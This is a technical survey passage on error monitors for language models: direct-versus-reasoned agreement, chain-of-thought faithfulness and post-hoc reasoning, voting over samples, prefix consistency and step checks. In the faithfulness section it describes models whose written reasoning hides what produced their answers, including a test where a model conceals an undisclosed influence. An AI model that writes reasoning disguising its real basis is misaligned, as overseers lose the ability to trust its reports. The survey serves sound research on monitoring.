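Whether the direct or the reasoned answer is more accurate can vary even within one test. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of common-sense puzzles, found that extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points on questions about social intent but lowered it in several other categories. A rule that always picks the type of answer that is more accurate overall will therefore pick the less accurate type in some categories. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes one way that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. Given a longer budget for a competition problem,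 a model changed its correct answer of 220 to 198 to correct for overcounting that had not occurred. The researchers read 80 cases in which an answer changed from right to wrong, and in 54 of them the model explicitly abandoned a correct answer.

With more than two labels, the two answers can differ and both be wrong. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, ran three open models with and without reasoning on seven sets of questions. They reported how accurate a system would be if it reasoned only when the direct answer was wrong. That system is right whenever either answer is right, so subtracting the published accuracies gives the following shares of all questions, in percent.

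| Model | Both right | Only reasoned right | Only direct right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.0 | 30.9 | 5.1 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.7 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1 | 26.0 | 4.7 | 16.2 |

When exactly one of the two answers is right, it is the reasoned answer 83% to 86% of the time. If these models release either answer, it should be the reasoned one.

The last column determines whether disagreement is also a useful flag for the reasoned answer, but the published totals don't show how often two wrong answers match. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoned answers are wrong 20.1% of the time. If two wrong answers always match, the monitor flags 36.0% of questions, but the reasoned answer is wrong on only 5.1% of all questions within that group. Its precision is then 14%, which is worse than flagging at random. If wrong answers never match, precision rises to 39% and every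 unflagged answer is right. The monitor beats random flagging if the two answers differ at least about a fifth of the time when both are wrong, which isn't a demanding condition. But it can fail on tasks where reasoning helps most, because many of the disagreements it flags occur when reasoning has fixed a mistake.

### Agreement as a sign of post-hoc reasoning

Researchers draw a less reassuring conclusion from the same comparison when they study faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Reasoning can be unfaithful by being post-hoc, meaning that the model writes it after its answer is settled. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that if a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, it didn't need the chain, and there is little reason to believe that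 the chain explains the answer.

Their main test for this is early answering. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model, cut each chain off after every sentence, and asked the model to answer from what was left. If the answer stops changing early, the remaining sentences can't have determined it. They summarized the results as the area over a curve. This area is 0 if even an empty chain always leads to the same answer as the full chain, and it grows as truncated chains lead to a different answer more often.

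| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the final answer on more than 60% of AQuA questions and less than 10% of the school science questions. A second test, which inserted a mistake into the chain of thought and let the model continue from there, ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so changes for the worse must have been almost as common as changes for the better. This makes it hard to choose between the two answers when they differ.

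Comparing the direct answer with the reasoned answer is the simplest form of early answering, because it removes the whole chain of reasoning. Lanham and colleagues used this comparison on models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning less often than the 13-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, agreement was higher for larger models and lower for harder sums. They concluded that larger, more capable models write less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

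Some of this agreement follows simply from high accuracy. If two answers are each right 96% of the time, as on ARC Easy, both must be right, and so agree, in at least 92% of cases, even if the model worked out every reasoned answer afresh. A high rate of agreement can mean that the chain does nothing or that the model can solve the problem with or without it, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

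Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined this problem with three families of open models. They wrote the measure as

agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[direct(x) = reasoned(x)]

where n is the number of questions and the bracket counts 1 when the two answers to question x match. Weak models often favour one answer letter whatever the question, and a model that always picks A agrees with itself perfectly. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the options and asking for a second direct answer:

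N = (1/n) Σ 1[direct(x) = direct(x̃)]

normalized agreement = agreement / N

Here x̃ is the same question with its options in a different order, and two answers match if they have the same letter. A model that always picks A has an agreement of 1 and an N of 1, so its normalized score is 1. A model that chooses among four options by their content will pick the same letter after a random shuffle about a quarter of the time, so its N is about 0.25. If its direct and reasoned answers agree on 90% of questions, its normalized score is about 0.90/0.25 = 3.6. The model that always picks A therefore has slightly higher raw agreement but a much lower normalized score.

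Before the correction, agreement had almost no linear relationship with accuracy across models and tasks (R² = 0.025). After the correction, R² was 0.74, meaning that a linear fit on accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the variation in agreement. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure might largely reflect accuracy, and doubted that it was a valid test of faithfulness. Some of the correlation may come from the correction itself, since N also falls as a model becomes good enough to choose answers by their content.

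Each point in the analysis that gave an R² of 0.74 was one model on a whole set of questions. The result shows that models whose answers agree more tend to be more accurate, but it doesn't show that a given model's agreement on a question indicates a correct answer. Letter bias, however, affects the monitor directly. If a model leans towards A in both passes, some of its answers will agree because of that bias, and shuffling the options between the two passes removes this agreement.

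### Whether the answer is right and whether the reasoning produced it

Faithfulness researchers ask whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, while people who build monitors ask whether the answer is correct. Reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether the answer is right or wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that in multi-step mathematics, models often recall the correct answer from memory but write flawed steps. A model can also follow its written steps closely to a wrong conclusion, as in Zhang's experiments with images.

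Post-hoc reasoning still matters for the monitor, because a reasoned answer that was settled in advance is in effect a copy of the direct one. Agreement between the two then adds no evidence that the answer is right. If there are two labels and each answer is right 80% of the time, the odds that the direct answer is right are 4 to 1. Agreement multiplies these odds by the chance of agreement when the direct answer is right, divided by the chance of agreement when it is wrong. If the two answers are independent, this factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If half the reasoned answers are copies, the factor is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. If all are copies, the factor is 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

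When a model settles on an answer before it reasons, its direct and reasoned answers will agree whether that answer is right or wrong. This weakens the monitor even when the answer is right, because the agreement gives the user no reason to trust the answer beyond the model's general accuracy.

Recent work suggests that models often reach their final answer early. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) collected trial answers from five reasoning models as they reasoned, and found that 41–52% of their reasoning came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. However, the first match may come before the model has settled on its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found about three short-lived changes of answer per chain of reasoning on multiple-choice and numerical questions, so a model can reach its final answer, leave it and return to it. *When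 Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds that reading a likely answer from a model's internal state doesn't prove that the model has settled on that answer. The paper also failed to reproduce, in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, earlier reports that the answer is readable near the start, though it used a weaker method than those reports.

There is less evidence about wrong answers, which are the ones a monitor needs to catch. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether the answer changed when chains were replaced with dots or had errors inserted, but only for responses in which the model had been correct. If models settle on an answer early mainly when they know it, the direct and reasoned answers can still differ when the model is wrong, and the monitor can use that difference. If models settle just as early on misconceptions, the two answers will tend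 to agree and the monitor will miss those errors.

Training could also remove the independence between the direct and reasoned answers. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models should be trained to give consistent answers to related inputs. They note that this training needs a separate reward for correct answers, or the model may learn a trivial solution, such as giving the same answer to everything. Even with that reward, training a model to make its direct and reasoned answers match would probably cause it to repeat some errors in both answers that a disagreement would otherwise have revealed. CoTT's contrastive loss carries a similar risk.

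Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, shows that a model's direct and reasoned answers can differ often even when nearly all its reasoned answers are correct. Four models each solved 100 school mathematics problems with reasoning and then answered again with only a number. Mehta scored a chain of reasoning as faithful if the two answers differed. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right on 98% of the problems when it reasoned, and its two answers differed 44% of the time. This is a fairly good faithfulness score by Mehta's measure, but the same disagreement would be close to useless as an error flag, because at most 2 of about 44 flagged answers could be wrong. The model needed its reasoning to solve many of the problems, and the monitor would have flagged the correct answer each time that reasoning succeeded.

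The study's most striking result is doubtful. Mehta reports that Claude Opus 4.5's faithfulness rose from 0.27 with one chain per problem to 0.89 with five, then fell to 0.66 with twenty, and suggests that the model overthinks when it has to produce several chains. But the score is an average over separate chains, all sampled in the same way and compared with the same kind of direct answer, so sampling more chains should make the average more precise without changing its expected value. The accuracy of 74.3% with five and twenty chains is also impossible on 100 problems, so some responses were probably missing. A fault in collecting or reading the answers seems more likely than overthinking.

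Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured faithfulness within a chain instead of comparing two answers. They used a language model to map which earlier steps logically support the answer. They then estimated how strongly the answer depends on those steps (D₂) and how much it depends on the rest of the chain besides (D₁). The answer's unfaithfulness is

D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

To test the measure, researchers told a model that an expert had endorsed its original answer and instructed it not to mention this. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the answer's unfaithfulness rose from 0.031 to 0.050, an increase that would be expected if the measure detects hidden influences.

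Across the models and datasets tested, unfaithful answers were more uncertain. The rank correlation between the unfaithfulness score and the spread of the model's probabilities over the answer ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. The correlation between unfaithfulness and error was much weaker, and its direction varied between datasets. For the largest model, wrong answers tended to have slightly lower unfaithfulness than right ones on the two mathematics sets, and higher unfaithfulness on a set of questions that require combining several facts. Unfaithfulness is therefore a poor sign of error, and where the score follows uncertainty, a monitor can get much the same information directly from the model's probabilities.

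### Tests on individual cases

Few studies have tested, case by case, whether disagreement between direct and reasoned answers detects errors in recent models. The closest is *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 1,433 factual questions that require several pieces of knowledge, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Each model answered directly, and then again with the question broken down into a checked list of simpler ones: which countries were founding members, what their capitals are, and which capital lies furthest north. If the two final answers differed in meaning, the method replaced the direct answer with "I don't know".

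Madhwal and colleagues reported the monitor's AUROC, which for a yes-or-no flag is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it doesn't flag. They also published the model's accuracy and the ratio of right answers that agree to right answers that don't. These three figures determine the monitor's coverage and selective risk. The results for GPT-5.1 on five of the six question sets are below, in percent and subject to small rounding errors. The published figures for the sixth are less consistent with each other.

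| Questions | Direct accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 86 | 94 | 10 | 69 | 32 |
| HotpotQA | 74 | 75 | 11 | 72 | 68 |
| FRAMES | 72 | 79 | 17 | 67 | 52 |
| CRAG | 65 | 81 | 25 | 75 | 41 |
| MuSiQue | 54 | 64 | 29 | 76 | 60 |

The flag works. Between 67% and 76% of flagged answers are wrong, well above the model's overall error rate on every set. On HotpotQA, withholding the flagged quarter of answers cuts the error rate from 26% to 11%. But the answers are free text, so if errors were independent, two wrong answers would almost never match, and agreeing answers would nearly always be right. The remaining errors are ones that GPT-5.1 made the same way twice, as it did with more than half of its mistakes on CRAG.

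When the leading models' two answers differed, both were wrong in 67% of the cases that Madhwal and colleagues analysed. For these questions, withholding both answers is usually better than choosing between them. The pattern is different in weaker models. On one set, Llama-3.3-70B's direct answers were right 45.5% of the time, and its accuracy was 26.8 percentage points higher with the simpler questions. Disagreement caught 90% of its direct errors there, but just releasing the second answer would have given most of the benefit.

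Madhwal and colleagues compared their disagreement monitor with asking the model whether it was sure of its answer. For GPT-5.1, the monitor had the higher AUROC on four of the six sets, but asking did better on CRAG (0.74 against 0.67). Flagging an answer if either check failed raised the AUROC on CRAG to 0.81, so the two checks catch partly different errors. However, the study did not compare the methods at equal coverage or include a threshold on the model's own probability.

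The experiment's design also limits what it shows about ordinary reasoning. The researchers supplied and checked the breakdown of each question, whereas a model writing its own chain of thought can choose a bad plan. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort throughout, so its direct answers probably followed some hidden reasoning. For that model, the test was more a comparison of two ways of prompting than of answers with and without reasoning.

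A fair test of direct-reasoned agreement would include the probability of the direct answer as well as that of the reasoned one, because the reasoned answer's probability can be misleading. Once a model has written a chain of reasoning that ends in a conclusion, it may give that conclusion a high probability whether or not it is true. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared two versions of a model that answers questions about images. Uncertainty over the answer separated wrong from right answers well in the version that answers directly (AUROC 0.899), but no better than guessing in the version that reasons first (0.492).

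### The cost of two passes

The monitor usually adds only a few words of output for someone who already uses the reasoned answer, but it adds the whole chain of reasoning for someone who uses direct answers. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests, reasoning added an average of 483 tokens (words or parts of words) per question for GPT-OSS-20B, 879 for Qwen3-32B and 1,265 for Qwen3-8B. Madhwal and colleagues' monitor used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, including the examples in its prompts. The extra time may not improve accuracy. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where three models predicted individual people's survey answers, reasoning took 3 to 21 times as long and changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

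Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried to use confidence gating to avoid unnecessary reasoning. The model first answers directly, then reasons only if its confidence in that answer is below a threshold. They set the threshold on a tenth of the questions, aiming to stay within one percentage point of the accuracy of reasoning every time. Of the four confidence scores they tested, the best for Qwen3-32B was of little use for GPT-OSS-20B, and vice versa. The best for Qwen3-32B was the probability of "true" in a self-check like Phalod's. With that score, the model skipped reasoning on 26% of questions and saved 171 tokens per question, about a fifth of the total. The best for GPT-OSS-20B was the gap in probability between the two likeliest next tokens. With that score, the model skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 13% of the tokens, presumably because those questions needed only short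 reasoning chains.

Gating also limits the monitor, because when the model is confident in its direct answer, there is no reasoned answer to compare. The monitor can check only low-confidence answers, which a probability threshold would already have flagged, and it misses confident mistakes that a second answer might have exposed. Catching those mistakes requires running the full chain on at least some of the questions that the gate would skip.

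## Agreement among repeated reasoning samples

In sampled self-consistency, the model reasons through the same question several times, and the signal is the share of reasoning chains that end in the same answer. Unlike direct-reasoned agreement, this method doesn't need a direct answer.

The chains differ because a language model normally picks each word partly at random, favouring likelier words. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues showed a model a few solved examples, sampled 40 chains for each new question, and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single chain to 74.4%.

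One of their questions is whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. The model's most likely chain claimed that it is, with no supporting reasoning. Other chains mentioned Albany, New York and reached the answer no. One of these had slightly wrong populations for both cities but still reached the right answer, so a vote among chains can be correct even when some of their steps are false.

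The vote also estimates a probability. If r is a chain of reasoning, the overall probability of answer y to question x is

p(y|x) = Σ p(r|x) · p(y|x, r)

This sum has the same form as the sum over seven fields that CoTT approximates with a single run. There are too many possible chains to run them all, so the vote share estimates the sum over chains from a sample. If the true value is 0.70, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.20 with five chains and 0.07 with 40.

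Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the whole chain. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same as with unweighted votes (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains. The vote share was more informative, since the winning answer was more often correct when more chains agreed on it. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

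### Three ways to score a vote

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of turning votes into a confidence score. Suppose a model is used to pick which hospital department should receive a letter, and ten reasoning chains are sampled. Six end in cardiology, three in neurology and one in pharmacy.

- **Agreement** is the share of votes for the leading answer, here 0.60.
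- **The first-second gap** is the leader's share minus the runner-up's, here 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30.
- **The entropy score** uses the whole distribution. If pᵢ is the share of answer i and k is the number of different answers, the score is 1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k. Here the sum is −0.898 and log 3 is 1.099, so the score is 1 − 0.817 = 0.18.

The measures differ in how they treat the votes that the leader did not get.

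| Votes | Agreement | Gap | Entropy score | Entropy before dividing by log k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.23 |

Agreement treats all three splits alike. The gap and the entropy score give the most confidence to the last one, where no other answer comes close to the leading one. Plain entropy ranks the splits in the opposite order because a greater variety of answers raises entropy, so anyone using vote entropy needs to know which version it is. The entropy score is also undefined for a unanimous vote because it divides by log 1, which is zero, and the natural fix is to set the score to 1 in that case.

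With only two labels, agreement, the gap between the two labels' shares, and the entropy score all rank cases in the same order, so they flag the same cases at any given coverage. The gap equals twice the agreement minus one, and the entropy score rises whenever agreement rises.

Lyu and colleagues sampled 40 answers per question from eleven models on nine reasoning datasets. They evaluated three measures of consistency among the answers using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. For GPT-4, all three measures scored between 0.114 and 0.119, compared with 0.154 for the better of two methods that asked the model to state its confidence. For the open model LLaMA-70B, agreement scored 0.154 and the model's own probability scored 0.252. That probability was an average over every word of the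 output, including any reasoning, so it is a weaker baseline than the probability of the answer alone.

The Brier score measures both calibration and ranking, but a monitor depends mainly on ranking. In a more direct test, the researchers tuned a threshold for each method and used it to separate right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the vote-based scores had more than twice the F1 score of stated confidence. On puzzles about family relationships, the methods differed little for GPT-3.5-turbo.

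Lyu and colleagues recommend the gap or the entropy score for models trained on both instructions and human feedback, and agreement for other models. They caution that their controlled comparison of training with and without human feedback used only one pair of models. Larger models were better calibrated when they reasoned before answering, which supports sampling whole reasoning chains and not just labels.

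### Errors that every sample repeats

Voting cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.90, five samples will all agree on it 59% of the time, but 40 samples will do so only 1.5% of the time. If the probability is 0.99, even 40 samples will all agree on it 67% of the time. Drawing more samples therefore makes chance agreement on a wrong answer rarer, but it does not expose errors that the model makes almost every time. The model's direct and reasoned answers also tend to be wrong together on these questions.

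Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, counted such errors in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered each of 130 prompts five times, and the majority answer was taken as final. The paper's measure, answer instability, is the plain entropy of the five answers. The prompts apparently did not request step-by-step reasoning, so the results apply more to repeated answers in general than to repeated chains of thought.

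| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers split | 61 | 38 | 99 |
| Answers unanimous | 40 | 381 | 421 |
| Total | 101 | 419 | 520 |

Flagging every split vote gives a precision of 62% and a recall of 60%. Coverage is 81%, and selective risk falls from 19.4% to 9.5%. A perfect monitor with the same number of flags would leave only two errors. The 421 unanimous cases all have an entropy of zero, so no entropy threshold can separate the 40 wrong answers among them from the right ones. If an error costs more than about 10.5 times as much as a review, reviewing every answer is cheaper than accepting the unanimous ones without review.

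The overall figures also overstate how well the signal works for classification. Instability had an AUROC of 0.963 on prompts that set a rule for the output, such as writing a sentence without digits. But the "answer" for these prompts was the result of a program checking whether each output obeyed the rule, and anyone with such a program can test the output directly instead of using a monitor. On multiple-choice questions, the task closest to classification, the AUROC was only 0.656, and the published accuracies imply that these questions accounted for 59 of the 101 errors.

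Arana and colleagues also compared instability with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. The two performed almost identically, but this comparison adds little because they grouped answers by exact match after standardizing the format, which made the measures practically the same.

### Contradictions between chains

Reasoning chains that reach the same answer may disagree in their intermediate steps. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues built a benchmark called R2PE to test whether such disagreements help detect wrong answers. The benchmark, published in 2025, has about 38,300 cases, each with five chains and a label for whether the majority answer was right. The cases are divided into 45 subsets, each pairing one of eight datasets with one model.

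One question is about the nationality of the actor who plays a Russian hostage taker in the film *Hostage for a Day*. GPT-4 answered American in four reasoning chains and Canadian, the correct answer, in a fifth. The chains also gave conflicting information about who the actor was, which the four-to-one vote doesn't show.

To use such conflicts, Xu and colleagues combine the vote with a measure of how well the chains support one another:

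score = (V + S) / 2, where V = 2v/n − 1

Here v is the number of votes for the leading answer and n is the number of chains. To compute S, a separate model estimates how strongly one sentence supports or contradicts another. For each sentence in one chain, the method finds the sentence in a second chain that supports it best. The pair's score is that of the least supported sentence in the first chain, and S is the average over all 20 ordered pairs. V is at most 1, and S lies between −1 and 1.

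For questions with open answers, the method flags a score below zero. It flags the answer in the film case because V is 0.6 and S is below −0.6. If all five chains agree, V is 1 and the score cannot fall below zero, so the method never flags a unanimous answer to an open question, however badly the chains contradict one another. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the threshold is 0.4, and the method flags a unanimous answer if S is below −0.2.

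Across the 45 subsets, adding contradictions raised F1, which combines a flag's precision and recall, by an average of 5.1 points over counting votes. It raised AUC-PR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, by 2.97 points. AUC-PR is the better guide because it covers every threshold, while F1 compares the methods at one threshold each, and so at different coverage. On open questions, the vote count flagged an answer only if it had fewer than three votes out of five. A rule requiring unanimity would have caught the film error without reading the chains.

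Xu and colleagues examined the cases in which the two methods disagreed about GPT-4's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The combined score caught 68 errors that the vote count missed, but it also flagged 53 correct answers that the vote count had passed. The extra flags were therefore right 56% of the time, so reviewing them is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 1.8 times as much as a review. Of the 53 false alarms, 18 came from mistakes by the model that compares sentences, which a better model might avoid. In another 14, the chains did conflict but the answer was right. The rest involved harmless extra information or different valid routes to the answer.

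The models in R2PE date from 2022 and 2023, include text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mixtral, and produce reasoning chains that are short by current standards. A single unsupported sentence sets the score of a whole pair, so longer chains would tend to lower S even when nothing is wrong. The thresholds would therefore probably have to change for current reasoning models.

### Regenerating the end of a chain

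Prefix consistency tests each chain separately. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, kept the first 75% of a chain, had the model write a new ending, and checked whether it reached the original answer again. Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test also cuts chains short, but it asks for an answer immediately, whereas prefix consistency lets the model continue reasoning and reach a different answer.

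The method relies on the difference between two reproduction rates:

r_C = probability that the answer returns, if the original answer was right

r_W = probability that the answer returns, if the original answer was wrong

The researchers measured both on five open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron3-30B, Nemotron2-9B and Ministral3-14B. The tests were three mathematics competitions (AIME 2025, HMMT February 2026 and Brumo 2025) and FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems. Right answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test, though the gap varied widely. The table gives four combinations, in percent, including those with the largest and smallest gaps.

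| Model | Test | r_C | r_W | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron3-30B | Brumo | 75.6 | 15.3 | 60.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | FrontierScience | 66.0 | 22.3 | 43.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME | 95.5 | 61.7 | 33.7 |
| Nemotron2-9B | FrontierScience | 45.0 | 37.5 | 7.4 |

Suppose an answer from GPT-OSS-120B is equally likely to be right or wrong. On the science problems, the chance that it is right rises to 66.0/(66.0 + 22.3), or 75%, if the answer returns and falls to 30% if it changes. On AIME, a change is more informative than a return. It lowers the chance to about 11%, whereas a return raises it only to 61% because wrong answers usually return as well.

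Iwase and colleagues used the test mainly to improve voting, by giving more weight to answers that return. With two possible answers, a chain whose answer changes gives equal weight to both sides and cancels out. Only the answers that return matter, so with enough chains the right answer wins if a single chain finds it with probability above

r_W / (r_C + r_W)

At GPT-OSS-120B's rates on the science problems, weighted voting needs about 25% of the samples to be correct, while ordinary voting needs more than 50%. Weighted voting can therefore overturn some wrong majorities, including some that a vote-based monitor would not have flagged.

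Weighted voting needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting, and up to 21 times fewer, to close 99% of the gap between single-chain accuracy and the best accuracy ordinary voting reached. It helped little where a single chain was already nearly as accurate as a vote. For example, Nemotron3-30B solved 90.2% of AIME problems with one chain and 96.7% with ordinary voting, and weighted voting needed more tokens than ordinary voting in that case.

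Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC for predicting whether a chain was right in 15 of the 20 combinations. For Nemotron2-9B, asking the model whether its answer was true did better on three of the four tests. Iwase and colleagues calculated these figures by comparing right and wrong chains for the same problem, leaving out problems on which the original chains were all right or all wrong. That suits voting, which chooses among answers to one problem. A monitor has to compare different problems and catch those on which every chain is wrong, so these figures do not show how well prefix consistency would work as a flag.

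### The geometry of a reasoning trace

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, estimated confidence from how close the text of a reasoning chain comes to each possible answer. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 a multiple-choice question without its options and had the model write four chains. They then split each chain into overlapping 30-word windows and converted each window and each option into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

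Let D_j be the average distance between option j and the second-to-last window of each chain. The closest option is the prediction, and its confidence is

exp(βD_j) / Σ exp(βD_i)

where the sum runs over all options and β is a number fitted on questions with known answers. A negative β means that closer options are more likely to be right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the sign reversed when the researchers used the last window instead. Their explanation is that the closing words restate whichever option the model has settled on, right or wrong.

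This score alone had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.82 on GPQA Diamond and on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The paper's main result comes from combining the score with the model's stated confidence and a measure called coverage, which here is unrelated to how many cases a monitor answers. With four chains, the combination had a median AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the vote share of eight chains, and it outperformed the vote share in all six pairings of model and test.

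The coverage measure makes this comparison hard to apply in practice. Another model proposes possible answers, and a judge model determines whether the correct one is among them. As the paper describes it, the judge needs the correct answer, which a monitor in use would not have. A fairer comparison omits the coverage measure, always uses the winner of the vote as the predicted answer, and scores that answer by either geometry or vote share. In this comparison, geometry improved the AUROC by a median of 0.060 across 18 settings.

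Geometry does not solve the problem of consistent error. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues split wrong answers into two groups: those where at least one chain had proposed the right answer, and those where none had. A good monitor should assign low confidence to both. Vote share and geometry both assigned higher confidence to the second group, in every pairing of model and test. For vote share, this follows partly from how voting works, since a chain that finds the right answer takes a vote away from the wrong one. Mistakes the model never avoids therefore look safer than those it sometimes avoids, which low agreement can expose. Stated confidence was the only type of score that was not consistently higher for the second group.

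### The cost in samples

At Lewis-Lim and colleagues' average of 879 tokens per chain for Qwen3-32B, five chains take about 4,400 tokens and 40 chains about 35,000.

| Method | Chains per question | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-reasoned agreement | 1 | One direct answer |
| Vote share | 3–5 for a useful estimate; little gain after 15–20 | None |
| Votes and contradictions | 5 | Sentence comparisons for 20 ordered pairs |
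| Prefix consistency | 1 or more | A new ending for each chain |
| Trace geometry | 4 | Embeddings of the windows and options |

The range for vote share comes from Lyu and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5-turbo. Prefix consistency could be the way to get a second reasoned answer with the least computation. If the new ending is as long as the old one, testing a single chain adds a quarter to its length, or about 1,100 tokens in total for the Qwen3-32B example. However, the second answer reuses the first three quarters of the original reasoning, so an error there can easily carry over.

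Sampling can also stop early. A monitor that flags any disagreement can stop at the first chain that gives a different answer, so it needs the full number of chains only when they all agree. When the aim is to pick an answer, Adaptive Consistency stops once the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. In Iwase and colleagues' tests, it used far fewer tokens than prefix-weighted voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME, where most chains were right. But for GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, Adaptive Consistency used 29% of the tokens that ordinary voting needed, while prefix-weighted voting used 5%.

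## Checking an intermediate step against its true value

A vote among samples misses any mistake that the model makes every time. Comparing an intermediate step with a value from outside the model can expose some of these mistakes, because it doesn't depend on the model giving different answers. For example, CoTT's Monitor 2 compares an abstract's predicted field with its recorded field.

### Sources of true values

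| True value | Typical source | Available when the model answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent category | A catalogue or database record | Sometimes |
| Entity type | A reference list of people, places and organizations | For listed entities |
| Laboratory reading | The patient's record | Once the result is in |
| Calculation | A program that repeats the calculation | If the inputs are on record |
| Reference rationale | An expert who has worked through the same case | Almost never |

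A monitor that checks an intermediate step against its true value can run on live cases only if that value is available when the model answers. An expert who supplies the value by writing out the reasoning has usually found the answer too, which leaves little for the model to do. Researchers can still use true values that exist only in a test set to measure how often steps are wrong and how strongly a wrong step predicts a wrong answer.

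The same kind of step can be checked only on test cases or also on live ones, depending on where the true value comes from. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) uses a language model to grade medical calculations, such as clinical risk scores. The grader receives the patient's note and the correct number, and judges the final answer and the reasoning separately. If a model reaches the right score but leaves out a required criterion, the grader marks its reasoning as wrong or only partly correct. This works only on test cases because the grader needs the correct number. In a hospital, a program could check live cases by recalculating the score from the recorded inputs.

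Single values are easier to check than prose. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade answers to 305 university problems, mostly in physics and mathematics. When the grader extracted the requested values and compared them with the reference values, it agreed with human experts on 98.0% of answers. When it compared the whole written solution with the instructor's, agreement fell to 89.7%, and the grader accepted about 20 wrong answers instead of about one. The study graded final answers, but a grader that compares long passages could overlook a wrong intermediate value in the same way.

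If the true value is available in time, it can be given to the model instead. For research abstracts, supplying the right field looked better than flagging a wrong one. Holding some known values back may still be useful. A hospital could ask a model to report a patient's potassium level from the notes even though the laboratory database already contains it. A model that reports the wrong level may have misread other parts of the notes that no database covers. The check helps only if such misreadings tend to occur together, which the hospital would have to test.

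### The four combinations of step and answer

The value of checking a step depends on how often the step and the answer are right or wrong together. Here are invented counts for 1,000 cases.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step right | 780 | 70 | 850 |
| Step wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The monitor flags the 150 cases with a wrong step. The answer is wrong in 90 of them, so precision is 60%. Those 90 are 56% of the 160 wrong answers. Of the 850 released answers, 780 are right, which raises accuracy from 84% to 91.8% at 85% coverage. A perfect monitor with the same number of flags would raise accuracy to 98.8%.

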